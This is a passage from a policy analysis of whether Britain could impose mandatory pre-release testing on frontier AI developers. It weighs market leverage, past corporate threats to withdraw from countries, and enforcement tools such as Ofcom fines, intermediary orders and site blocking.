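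Cloud computing is a more serious dependence than chatbots. *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick* (Martin, 2026) quotes an official of BCS, the British computing institute, on Britain's "acute dependency" on services such as Amazon's, which the health service, the tax authority, the police and the courts use. Withdrawing a model would not remove those services. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell frontier models, and ministers would think carefully before starting a dispute with a company that hosts government services.

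Martin also interviewed the political scientist Henry Farrell, who advises smaller powers to arrange alternative suppliers and look for counter-leverage. In the calculation, alternative suppliers reduce what Britain would lose, which can make a minister's threat more believable even though Britain is no more valuable to the developer.

### When a market sets rules for the world

Some regulators influence products far outside their territory without ordering anyone to change them. Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU was the only jurisdiction that could do this alone across many areas of law. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions, all of which a jurisdiction must meet:

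1. It has a consumer market so large that global companies cannot afford to avoid it.
2. It has institutions able to write and enforce rules.
3. It has the political will to make strict ones.
4. It regulates something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go abroad.
5. The company finds it impractical or unprofitable to follow different rules in different places.

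The fifth condition, non-divisibility, explains why some rules spread to other countries and others do not. A company may follow one standard everywhere for legal reasons. Bradford's example is global mergers, which companies cannot complete country by country. Other reasons are technical or economic, and some companies want the same reputation everywhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the EU's draft AI Act. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or make two versions. The larger the market and the less its customers react to higher prices or lower quality, the more likely the company is to stay.

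The second decision depends heavily on when the two versions have to diverge, which the paper calls forking. Early forking changes something basic, such as the training data, and may mean training a second model. Late forking makes a more superficial change, as when Tesla used a software update to restrict its driver-assistance system only in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung expected rules that require early forking to spread further, since a company would rather sell one model than maintain two. They expected little spread from a rule that chatbots must identify themselves, because a company could comply by showing a notice only to Europeans. DeepSeek's Italian-language warnings later fitted that prediction.

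### Britain against the five conditions

Britain's weakest point is market size. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more. If the hypothetical developer earned 15% of its revenue there, £1.8 billion of its yearly profit would be at stake. The EU could then impose a worldwide delay costing more than 4% of revenue, about four times what Britain could. The British market is still worth a lot to a developer, but a developer could do without it.

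Regulatory capacity is mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung cite the Commission's early estimate that each member state would need between 1 and 25 more staff to enforce the AI Act. AISI's technical staff is already several times larger than that, but AISI still has no legal powers.

Britain currently fails the test of political will because the government has not introduced a bill. If it did, the rules would not all have to be stricter than the EU's and California's. Siegmann and Anderljung note that one stricter requirement is enough to have an effect abroad, and compulsory testing before release could be that requirement.

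British consumers mostly meet the fourth condition, because few would move abroad to get access to a model. Businesses, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue, can shift their purchases more easily. An international bank could buy access through its New York office. A law could still cover the bank's British staff, since they would be using the model in Britain, but a regulator would find the purchase harder to detect.

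Non-divisibility depends on the condition. A rule on training affects the model everywhere, but developers can easily set different launch dates for different countries, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected some companies to release products elsewhere before Europe. The wait would therefore apply worldwide only because British law required it. Test results are harder to confine to one country. If AISI published evidence that a model helped people attack hospitals, customers in Canada and Germany would want to know why the developer was still selling it.

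Non-divisibility can do a small market more harm than good. When a rule applies to a product as a whole, a company selling to the EU may follow it worldwide because the European market is worth the expense. The same company would weigh that expense against a much smaller British profit, and might leave Britain. Bradford's theory works for a regulator whose market companies cannot leave. Britain has to keep the cost of complying worldwide low enough that companies stay.

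### Dependence and bargaining strength

Several British writers think Britain has little to bargain with. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) calls Britain's international leverage "limited" because the country lacks America's influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets, and China's economic weight. The paper still recommends a British regulator for the most advanced AI development. Sackley goes further, arguing that American companies keep control of model weights, updates and safety decisions even when the computers are in Britain.

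That is a good argument against expecting data centres to give ministers control over a model's development. It matters less for a testing duty, because AISI can examine a model it does not own. The Cambridge brief identifies a dependence that matters more to a regulator, warning that competition policy gives way when people see intervention as a threat to inward investment. The £27 billion from Microsoft and Google then adds to the companies' leverage, and ministers who fear losing it may drop a condition that the developer would have accepted.

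Cavanaugh and Singer argue that Britain is stronger than it looks. Besides AISI, they point to young British chip companies such as Fractile and OLIX, and to research strengths that have attracted Alphabet's drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. They suggest that Britain could offer these to the United States and China in return for access to AI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute similarly told Martin that Britain must build critical technologies that others depend on. The usual example is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips.

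Britain has nothing comparable yet. Fractile and OLIX may become important suppliers, but a developer that refused a British condition next year would not risk its chip supply. AISI is an asset today, but two months after Cavanaugh and Singer published their article, the White House's request was enough to interrupt its access to new models. AISI's reputation makes developers more willing to cooperate when they see a benefit, and it would make a legal duty easier to obey. But it does not replace the leverage Britain gets from the £420 million that the hypothetical developer would lose by leaving.

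## Judging a company's threat to withdraw

The hypothetical developer would lose £420 million a year by leaving Britain, but this gives ministers leverage only if they are willing to risk its departure. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he opposed a law requiring independent tests of frontier models before release. He said the problem would come if Britain legislated and then "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

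Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had called for such tests the day before, at a diplomatic conference in Doha. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that she asked developers from Silicon Valley to Shanghai to open their models to independent testers before release. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her reason, "Released models cannot be recalled". According to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026), she compared the tests to safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and wanted them for open-weight models too.

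Metreweli was addressing developers, so she and Reynolds could both be right. Testing might be a good habit for the industry even if a British statute is a bad way to bring it about. The case against a statute depends on whether companies would withdraw because of it, and Reynolds was describing a risk rather than a threat made by a named company.

"Access" can also mean either British customers' use of the models or AISI's early look at them. Constantin relays a report in The Guardian that officials fear AISI would lose its early look if a new regulator were created. A company can stop helping AISI without giving up any customers, so AISI's access is much easier to lose.

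### Four kinds of withdrawal

In a full exit, a company stops serving the country altogether. Imgur, an American image-sharing site, did this in September 2025, when it blocked British visitors weeks after the data protection regulator warned its owner of a possible fine over children's data. But Imgur is a free site funded by advertising, and it probably had far less to lose in Britain than a company that sells AI to banks.

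Instead of withdrawing, a company can withhold a feature and keep selling the rest of its service. It keeps most of its revenue, and customers who miss the feature may blame the government. It can also delay a launch, which is even easier to reverse and easy to explain as caution.

Cancelled investment is harder to judge because the public cannot see what the company would have done otherwise. In September 2025 the American drug company Merck abandoned a £1 billion research centre already under construction in London, complaining that British governments undervalued new medicines. But companies also drop projects for their own reasons and blame the government, and some complain and then invest anyway, as Microsoft did after its dispute with the CMA over Activision. Getty's warning about its British business was partly of this kind.

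### Threats and what followed

The best-documented threats concern news, encryption and one early draft of the EU's AI Act.

| Case | Threat | What the company did | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Australia, 2021 | Close its search engine there | Stayed and signed deals with publishers | None | Government softened the law |
| Facebook, Australia, 2021 | Withhold news | Blocked news | 8 days | Government softened the law; Facebook signed deals, then let them lapse |
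| Meta, Canada, 2023 | Withhold news | Blocked news | From August 2023, and still in place at the end of 2025 | Meta pays nothing under the law |
| Google, Canada, 2023 | Withhold links to news | Stayed and negotiated | None | Google pays C$100m a year |
| OpenAI, EU, 2023 | Full exit | Took the remark back | Two days | OpenAI stayed and later signed the EU's code |
| WhatsApp and Signal, UK, 2023 | Refuse to comply, and lose the British market if necessary | Stayed | None | Parliament passed the power; Ofcom had not used it by the end of 2025 |
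| Apple, UK, 2025 | Withhold services rather than weaken their security | Withheld its strongest cloud encryption | From February 2025, and still in place at the end of 2025 | Britain reportedly narrowed its demand |

Australia planned a code that would make large platforms bargain with news publishers over payment. In January 2021 Google told a Senate committee that the code would leave it "no real choice" but to close its search engine in the country. Google handled about 95% of Australian searches and Microsoft's Bing under 5%. Microsoft said it could accept the code and would be glad to grow. Google signed deals with several publishers and kept its search engine open.

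Facebook had made a smaller threat, to block news for Australian users, and did so on 18 February 2021. It also blocked the pages of some health departments and emergency services, which it said was a mistake. Five days later the government agreed to amendments, which require the treasurer to consider a company's existing deals before making it subject to the code. Publishers received roughly A$200 million a year from Google and Facebook, although no treasurer had applied the code to either company. In March 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent, said it would not renew its deals, and that December the government proposed a charge on large platforms that do not pay publishers.

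Canada passed a similar law in June 2023, but it applied only to platforms that carried news, so Meta could avoid it by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram, which it did from August. Meta kept the block in place during that summer's wildfires, when people who had fled their homes could not share news about the fires on either platform. Google had also threatened to remove Canadian news, but in November it agreed to pay C$100 million a year. The government had earlier estimated that the law would cost Google C$172 million a year.

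The two companies probably responded differently because removing news harms a search engine more than it harms Facebook. Meta said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and firms that estimate internet traffic found almost no change in Canadian use of Facebook in the first month without news.

In London in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to a draft of the AI Act that might have treated ChatGPT as a high-risk system, and said that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. The final Act gave general-purpose models a separate, lighter set of duties, so OpenAI never had to choose between leaving and complying with the rule Altman had objected to.

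WhatsApp and Signal never had to choose between complying with a British scanning order and leaving the country. Britain's Online Safety Bill included a power for Ofcom, the communications regulator, to make messaging services look for child abuse images, even in encrypted messages that only the sender and recipient can read. Signal's president said it would "100% walk" rather than weaken its encryption. The head of WhatsApp said it would refuse to comply, and pointed out that 98% of its users lived outside Britain. Parliament passed the power, but a minister told the Lords that Ofcom could use it only where the scanning was technically feasible.

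In early 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud data, reportedly belonging to users anywhere in the world. On 21 February Apple stopped offering new British users Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts backups and photographs so that even Apple can't read them. French customers kept the setting. Withdrawing it in Britain did not satisfy an order that covered users everywhere, so Apple also challenged the order at a tribunal. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had given up the demand. By October the Financial Times was reporting a new order, limited to British users.

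### AI products that arrived late

The most common kind of withdrawal for AI is a delayed launch. This table shows the wait after the first American launch for six well-known consumer products.

| Product | American launch | Wait in the UK | Wait in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's first chatbot | March 2023 | None | Almost 4 months |
| Claude app, Anthropic | July 2023 | None | 10 months |
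| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | About a year | Almost 18 months |
| AI Overviews, Google's search summaries | May 2024 | 3 months | 10 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | 6 weeks | 5 months |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | December 2024 | Almost 12 weeks | Almost 12 weeks |

We can't tell from these six cases how common delay is, because products that reached Europe on time made no news. The reasons for delay varied. Ireland's data protection regulator held up Bard because Google had not given it enough information, and it asked Meta to pause plans to train on Europeans' posts. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Some of the delay in Britain had nothing to do with law. Apple, for example, was adapting its features to British English, and users who set their iPhones to American English could use them from the first day.

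British data protection law is close to the EU's, yet Britain waited less time than the EU for every product except Sora. The wording of a law therefore explains only part of a delay. A company also considers how strictly the regulator will apply the law and how large the fine could be.

All six are consumer products, and several raised questions about personal data. Models sold to businesses through a programming interface have tended to arrive sooner. European companies could buy access to Claude that way before the app opened to European consumers. A testing rule would also apply to models sold to businesses, so it might delay releases that data protection law did not.

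These waits support both sides of the argument about testing. They show that developers will keep a product out of a market several times the size of Britain's for most of a year, which makes a threat to launch late in Britain believable. But developers can also tolerate waits much longer than 30 days in a large part of the world. A European delay doesn't affect American sales, however, whereas the rule drafted earlier would delay launches in every country.

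### Signs of a credible threat

An official who has to judge a new threat can look for several signs in this record.

Companies fight hardest when they cannot confine a condition to one country. A messaging service that weakens its encryption for British users also weakens it for anyone abroad who writes to them, which is why WhatsApp's head talked about the 98% of his users outside Britain. A condition that applies in only one country can still set a precedent for others. Canada copied Australia's requirement that platforms pay for news, and Meta may have refused to pay partly to discourage a third country from doing the same. OpenAI had no such worry about the age button it added in Italy.

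A company loses more by withdrawing when rivals can take its users. Microsoft was ready to serve nearly all of Google's search users in Australia, so if Google had closed its search engine there, it would have had to win them back. Meta took no such risk when it blocked news in Canada, because people who came to Facebook for their friends stayed and looked for news elsewhere or went without it.

A threat to withdraw part of a service is more believable than a threat to leave, because the company can punish the government without losing the market. The companies in the table that carried out threats, Facebook in Australia, Meta in Canada and Apple in Britain, all withheld a feature. None of the companies that talked about a full exit left, but this does not show that they were bluffing, because in each case the government softened the rule or never used it. An official can conclude only that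 full exits by large companies are rare and that governments often give ground before a threat is tested.

A company's past behaviour is a good guide to whether it will carry out a threat, so long as the official compares similar cases. After Facebook blocked news in Australia, Canadian ministers should have expected Meta to do the same in Canada two years later. Google closed its news service in Spain in 2014, after a law required it to pay publishers, and did not reopen it until 2022. It kept its main search engine running throughout, so a threat to remove Google News was more credible than a threat to remove Google Search. Meta told investors in 2022 that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe because of restrictions on sending data to the United States. The following year, European regulators fined it €1.2 billion over those transfers, and both services stayed. Companies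 must warn investors about unlikely events, so such a warning is weak evidence that a company plans to leave.

### Whether a testing rule would drive developers out

Developers have a reason to resist the 30-day testing rule drafted earlier, because £386 million of its estimated £420 million yearly cost falls outside Britain. In this respect the rule is more like the order to Apple than a warning label. But a back door would have made Apple's product permanently worse, whereas a month of testing by AISI would leave a model unchanged or make it safer, and much of that month can overlap with the developer's own tests.

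But the developer would find it hard to give up its customers, because rivals bound by the same duty could stay and take them. Selling AI to businesses is more like running a search engine, whose users can easily switch to a rival, than like carrying news on a social network.

A partial step is available, and the draft does not quite close it. Because the duty covers only companies that supply frontier models in Britain, the developer could escape it by withdrawing all of those and selling only smaller ones there. Suppose the smaller models kept half of its British revenue:

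lost UK profit = 30% × (£1.4bn − £0.7bn) = £210m

The developer would then give up £210 million to avoid a duty costing £420 million, so it should refuse, even though it would only break even by leaving Britain completely. If the smaller models kept only a tenth of the revenue, the developer would lose £378 million and the choice would be much closer.

Parliament could close this gap by applying the duty to any company that builds frontier models and sells any AI product in Britain. The developer would then have to comply or leave entirely. That would increase Britain's leverage, but a refusal would do much more damage. Ministers who doubt that they can win may prefer to let companies avoid the duty by withdrawing only part of their service, as Canada accidentally did with Meta.

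AI companies have responded differently to European regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice, and OpenAI met most of the Italian regulator's demands within a month. Meta refused to sign the code, and since 2024 the licences for its Llama models that handle images have excluded people and companies based in the EU. Ministers should therefore believe Meta if it threatens to withhold a model from Britain.

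OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore look unlikely to leave Britain entirely over a fixed 30-day test, as long as the decision is commercial. They would be more likely to launch late there if the law's drafting allowed it, keep their largest models out of the country, or give AISI only what the law required. This estimate would change if a developer's own government told it not to comply, because the company would then have to weigh more than British profits against the cost of a test.

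### Weighing Reynolds's objection

Reynolds can argue that even a small chance of losing the best models is too much, because British security teams would lose tools that attackers abroad still had. He does not need to show that an exit is likely. Business Quarter reports that he made a version of this argument, saying that legislation could leave Britain without the technology it needs to deal with AI's own risks. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. An official could cite that result as a reason either to test models sooner or to avoid ever losing access to them.

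A rough calculation shows how much depends on the probability. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites an estimate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. Suppose a testing law made every leading developer leave for a year, and that Britain lost a whole year's gain:

1% chance of exit: 1% × £38bn = £380m

10% chance of exit: 10% × £38bn = £3.8bn

For comparison, the cyberattack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. With a 1% chance of exit, the law would be worth the risk if it prevented one attack of that size every five years. At 10%, it would have to prevent two a year, which would be difficult for a testing requirement to achieve.

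Both figures are probably too high. The £38 billion comes from the top of the estimated range and covers all AI, including open models and software that would stay in Britain. The developers are also unlikely to leave all at once. AISI already tests many models by agreement, so the law's estimated benefit should include only the tests that would not otherwise have happened. The law might do more to reduce other harms, such as help with biological weapons, which are harder to price.

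Constantin reports that Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That is legally correct, but it does not resolve a minister's worry that companies will stop selling there.

Voluntary access is not safe either. The White House interrupted it in September, even though no British law had provoked the move. Ministers who avoid legislating face the same risk and have no remedy when access is interrupted.

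The prospect of a law may also be one reason companies cooperate. The Next Web described the American government's testing agreements as commitments that companies can abandon at any time, and argued that companies accept them because the alternative is legislation. If British cooperation works the same way, a minister who goes on television to rule out a law weakens the arrangement he is trying to protect. This argument has limits, because American developers have more reason to fear Congress than Parliament, and some of them value AISI's work for its own sake.

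Reynolds's colleagues have also been less cautious than he was. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the government added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If the mere existence of such a law would make developers leave, ministers should not have proposed it. They could answer that a power they may seldom use burdens a developer much less than a compulsory wait before every launch. That is true, but then the objection is to the burden of the duty, which Parliament can adjust, and not to legislation as such.

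His claim that no single country could pass such a law is too strong. South Korea has passed a law that binds frontier developers, and none of them is known to have left. However, the law does not require outside testing, so it gave them little reason to leave.

Reynolds's objection is strong against a long or open-ended worldwide delay, and against any duty that Washington tells developers to ignore, but much weaker against a short, fixed test. Ministers could also learn more about the risk before taking it. Canada's law took effect six months after it passed, and in that time Meta blocked news and Google came to terms. A similar gap in a British Act would make each developer show what it intended to do while ministers could still change the number of days. Business Quarter notes that the government wants to be able to act before international negotiations finish, and a duty that Parliament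 had passed but not yet brought into force would fit that plan.

### Threats that nobody records

The cases in the table of threats are public because a government had published a bill or issued an order, or because a company had acted. Threats that work early leave less evidence. If a company tells a minister in private that it would have to reconsider its plans, and the minister drops the idea, historians have no record of the threat.

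Governments sometimes delay rules without a company having to threaten to leave. When ministers put off Britain's promised AI bill in early 2025, The Guardian reported that they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making the country less attractive to AI companies. Companies can also avoid a rule by offering an alternative. In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) saw developers' closer relationships with testing bodies as part of an effort to avoid strict American and British rules.

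The record therefore probably understates how often the fear of withdrawal works. It doesn't show how many of those private threats were bluffs, because nobody tested them. It also leaves out companies that complained about a new rule but complied, as most companies do with most rules. These omissions bias the record in opposite directions, and there is no reason to think they cancel out.

Ministers could judge these threats better if they asked for them in writing and published them with the other responses to a consultation. A developer that says it would leave should have to name the product, the date and the clause it cannot accept, and explain why it sells in Europe under rules with larger fines. Some developers would decline, and officials could then give their warnings less weight. Publication would also let competitors respond. Google made its Australian threat at a public hearing,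 and twelve days later Microsoft said publicly that it would stay.

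## Enforcing against a developer based abroad

A developer that dislikes a British condition can also keep selling in Britain and ignore it. A regulator would first ask for documents, then fine the company, and only later try to cut off the service, because cutting it off also hurts its users. The best British evidence comes from competition cases and from Ofcom's enforcement of the Online Safety Act, mostly against small foreign websites. Ofcom's powers may soon matter more for AI. Linklaters (2026) expects ministers to use a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act by the end of the year.

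### Documents held overseas

To prove that a company broke a testing rule, a regulator needs records of how much computing power went into the model and who used it before launch. A frontier developer probably keeps those records in California.

The CMA had a similar problem with German carmakers. It suspected BMW, Volkswagen and others of colluding over the recycling of old vehicles, and demanded documents from the German parent companies as well as their British subsidiaries. BMW's UK subsidiary replied that it had no access to its parent's files, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's note *Court of Appeal confirms the CMA has the power*. In December 2022 the CMA fined BMW's parent company £30,000, plus £15,000 for each further day it failed to comply, which Macfarlanes says was the legal maximum.

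The carmakers initially won. In February 2023 the Competition Appeal Tribunal and the High Court, in a joint judgment, called the CMA's reading of its powers "aggressively extraterritorial", as Travers Smith reported. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that result in *CMA v VW BMW* (2024). The Competition Act lets the CMA demand documents from "any person", and the court found no territorial limit in those words, according to Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers acted for the CMA. The CMA can also address a demand to an "undertaking", meaning a whole business, even one made up of several companies, and the whole business must then comply. The judges feared that any other answer would create "a perverse incentive" for cartels to organise offshore, according to City AM's *CMA wins appeal in bid to get overseas data*. In April 2025 BMW and Volkswagen were among the carmakers that settled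 the cartel case and agreed to pay fines.

The judgment interprets one section of the Competition Act, so an AI law would need its own clause, though its drafters could borrow that section's wording. The law would also need larger penalties, because a developer with £40 billion in yearly revenue takes in £15,000 about every 12 seconds.

A large company is more likely to fight a demand in court than to ignore it. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's requests for data on how they moderate content, and lost because they could not show that the burden was disproportionate (Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*). Even a company that loses can benefit from the delay. BMW's case took 13 months from the fine to the Court of Appeal's judgment, and a frontier developer could release several models in that time.

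Documents also show only what the company wrote down. Ofcom can issue a remote inspection notice and watch a company's algorithms and moderation systems at work, which may suit AI better than document requests. Linklaters reports that Ofcom was exploring the use of this power in May 2026. An AI law could let AISI examine a model in the same way while it ran on the developer's own computers.

### Why 4chan has not paid

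4chan is an American message board where people post anonymously. On 14 April 2025 Ofcom asked it for a copy of its assessment of the risk from illegal content, which the Online Safety Act requires. 4chan did not provide it, and Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records the penalties that followed. In October Ofcom fined the company £20,000 for failing to answer two information requests, plus £100 a day up to a maximum of £6,000. On 19 March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000, including £450,000 for failing to keep children away from pornography. Further daily penalties could add up to £48,000.

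The legal maximum is far higher, at the greater of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, but Ofcom's difficulty is collecting the money. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) explains that if a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom asks a British court to confirm the fine as a debt, and bailiffs can seize and sell the assets. If the company has none, Ofcom needs a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. 4chan says it has no presence or operations outside the United States.

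An American court could refuse enforcement on two grounds, both of which Judge Rudolph Contreras mentioned in September when he ruled on 4chan's lawsuit. First, American courts generally do not enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and 4chan argues that Ofcom's demands breach the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Second, American courts do not have to enforce foreign penalties. Most states have a statute for collecting foreign money judgments, but these statutes typically exclude fines.

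The second ground matters more for AI, because an American court could decline to collect a British fine whatever the fine was for. A duty to show a model to testers interferes with speech much less than a rule about what people may post, although a developer could argue that a compulsory wait before release restrains publication.

4chan and Kiwi Farms, another forum, had sued Ofcom in August 2025 to stop it from applying the Act to them. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits. He wrote that the companies wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He did not decide whether the fines violate the Constitution, so 4chan can still make that argument if Ofcom tries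 to collect them.

Two bills in Congress would remove the protection that won Ofcom the case. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes 4chan's lawyer, who says the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act would both let Americans sue foreign regulators over orders the bills treat as censorship. In late October the GRANITE Act was before both the House and the Senate, and the HOMEFRONT Act was before the House. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

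### What the unpaid fines show

Companies had paid two of the eleven fines under the Online Safety Act by 20 October 2026, when Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave evidence to MPs. According to a report that Tsai relays, four of the sites with unpaid fines had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. Dawes said that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point when "we won't be able to recover that money".

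However, some companies obeyed the rule without paying the fine. The pornography company AVS added age checks to its sites after Ofcom fined it £1 million in December 2025 (Ofcom, *Enforcing the Online Safety Act*, 2025), but then missed the deadline to pay (MLex, *Porn company AVS fails to pay UK online safety fine*, 2026). Another provider had introduced age checks by the time Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000 in September. Both cases were mostly successes if the aim is to change what a company does.

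The sites that defied Ofcom also differ from a frontier developer in having few staff and no British office or business customers. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026), Preston Byrne, an American lawyer who represents 4chan, counts about 200 American platforms that Ofcom has targeted with orders. He says only four refused, all of them his clients. He uses these figures to show how far Ofcom reaches, but they also suggest that outright defiance is rare.

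### Subsidiaries and managers

A foreign developer's London office may contain property that a court could seize, but that property may belong to a British subsidiary. English law treats each company in a group as separate, so if a regulator fines the American parent, bailiffs cannot normally take the subsidiary's computers. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom hold several companies in a group liable for the same breach, and an AI law would need a similar clause.

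The most valuable thing in Britain may be money that customers owe. The hypothetical developer earns £1.4 billion a year there, so if every customer paid a month in arrears, they would owe at any time:

£1.4bn ÷ 12 ≈ £117m

A court can order someone who owes a debtor money to pay the creditor instead. This would not work for customers who pay in advance, or for sales through a cloud company that settles its account with the developer in the United States.

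The regulator can also hold individuals responsible. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who is responsible for answering an information request. That manager can go to prison if the company fails to answer and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent this. But a broader criminal duty could punish someone who had no control over the breach, such as a head of sales in London who does not decide when engineers in San Francisco release a model. It would also encourage companies to keep their senior people out of Britain. Extradition would seldom help, because the conduct must normally be a serious crime in both countries.

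A company with staff and customers in the country is therefore easier to enforce against, even if the regulator never seizes anything. Its salespeople want to keep their jobs, and lawyers for customers such as banks may tell them to stop buying from a supplier that is breaking the law. Meta had this kind of business to protect in the UK when it sold Giphy on the CMA's orders.

### App stores, payment firms and cloud hosts

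If the company will not obey, the regulator can turn to other companies that have British assets. Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers and search engines stop serving a website. If that is not enough, or would probably not be enough, to prevent significant harm, section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows Ofcom to seek an order that blocks access to the site through internet providers and app stores.

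Each intermediary controls only part of the service. If Apple and Google removed a chatbot from their British app stores, people could still use the website or the copies already on their phones. If card companies refused payments, the developer would lose its subscribers but could still serve free users, and large customers could pay by bank transfer.

Cloud companies would be the most useful target for orders against a foreign AI developer, because so many businesses buy models through them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have large British operations and would probably obey a court. The Online Safety Act's list of intermediaries was not written with model resale in mind, so an AI law should name resale explicitly. An order could still miss some British use of the model. For example, a British insurer may buy its customer-service software from an Irish company whose servers call the model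 from Dublin. To cover such cases, the order would have to forbid supply to British customers through another company's product, and the cloud company may not know who those customers are.

### Blocking, and the forum that blocked itself

A network block requires internet providers to stop connecting their customers to a site. Ofcom has found it hard to get one. The first service it investigated under the Act was a suicide forum, run from the United States, which press reports link to more than 130 British deaths. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 and said it was preparing to apply for a block. The forum then closed a gap in its own block on British visitors.

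Ofcom (2026) announced in July that it had no legal way left to act against the forum. A court can order a block only while a service is still breaking the rules, and the forum was no longer available to most people in Britain. The provider had not paid its fine, but that is not grounds for a block. Ofcom also said it could not regulate how people elsewhere use a site.

Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, proposed in an October letter to a Lords committee that Ofcom be able to seek blocks in advance against sites that could easily return, and blocks solely for unpaid fines (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). He also wanted a lower standard of proof for urgent orders, and orders that extend automatically to copies of a blocked site. He warned, though, that going through the courts is not especially fast.

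Blocking an untested AI model would punish the developer, but it would not undo the breach, because attackers abroad could still use the model.

### How Brazil made X comply

In 2024 Brazil used most of these methods against X at once. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, had ordered X to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened its representative with arrest, but Brazilians could still use the network. On 28 August Moraes gave the company 24 hours to appoint a new representative. When it refused, he ordered internet providers on 30 August to block X.

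Moraes had also frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, on the grounds that Elon Musk controlled both Starlink and X. In September banks transferred 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) from the two companies to the treasury, about 11 million of it from Starlink. Moraes then released the accounts. A few days later a change in how X routed its traffic restored access for many Brazilians, and Moraes imposed a further fine of 5 million reais a day.

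X then blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid the remaining fines, which brought the total to about 28.6 million reais ($5.2 million). Moraes lifted the ban on 8 October, 39 days after ordering it.

The fines were trivial for Musk, so losing one of X's larger markets probably mattered more. Many Brazilians had moved to a rival network, Bluesky, and X risked not getting them back. Google was in a similar position in Australia, where a rival was also ready to take its users.

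Britain could not simply copy the method. Moraes gave the orders and then judged whether X had obeyed them. Other judges reviewed the ban only after it had begun. Starlink objected that it was a separate company with other shareholders. A British court would need clear words in a statute to take one company's money to pay another's fine. Many frontier developers also have no sister company with accounts in the country, though Google does.

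### VPNs and copied weights

Moraes threatened anyone who used a VPN to reach X with a fine of 50,000 reais a day. He also told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps but withdrew that order within hours. VPNs are less of a problem with paid AI services, because the developer can check the customer's payment card and business address as well as the internet connection. A developer that has agreed to keep a model out of Britain can shut out most ordinary customers this way, but it has no reason to help if the regulator has imposed the block against its wishes.

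Published weights are much harder to control. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers. About a week later somebody posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people went on sharing the files. A British regulator would be in a weaker position than Meta, which owned the model.

The files are large, but not large enough to stop people from copying them. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes if each needs half a byte. On an ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second, downloading it would take:

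(500 × 10⁹ × 8) ÷ (100 × 10⁶) = 40,000 seconds ≈ 11 hours

Running the model is a bigger obstacle, because a model this size needs several specialised chips. Most people would rent them or use a company that hosts the model, so a ban on hosting it for British customers would affect most ordinary users. The regulator could also tell banks and hospitals not to run untested models. A criminal group could still rent a server abroad, or alter and rename the model so that a host would not recognise it.

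The regulator's best chance to act is before a developer publishes a model's weights, when it can still order the company to wait. That works for Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have all published weights and have British operations, but it works badly for a Chinese developer with few or no British assets.

### The first ninety days

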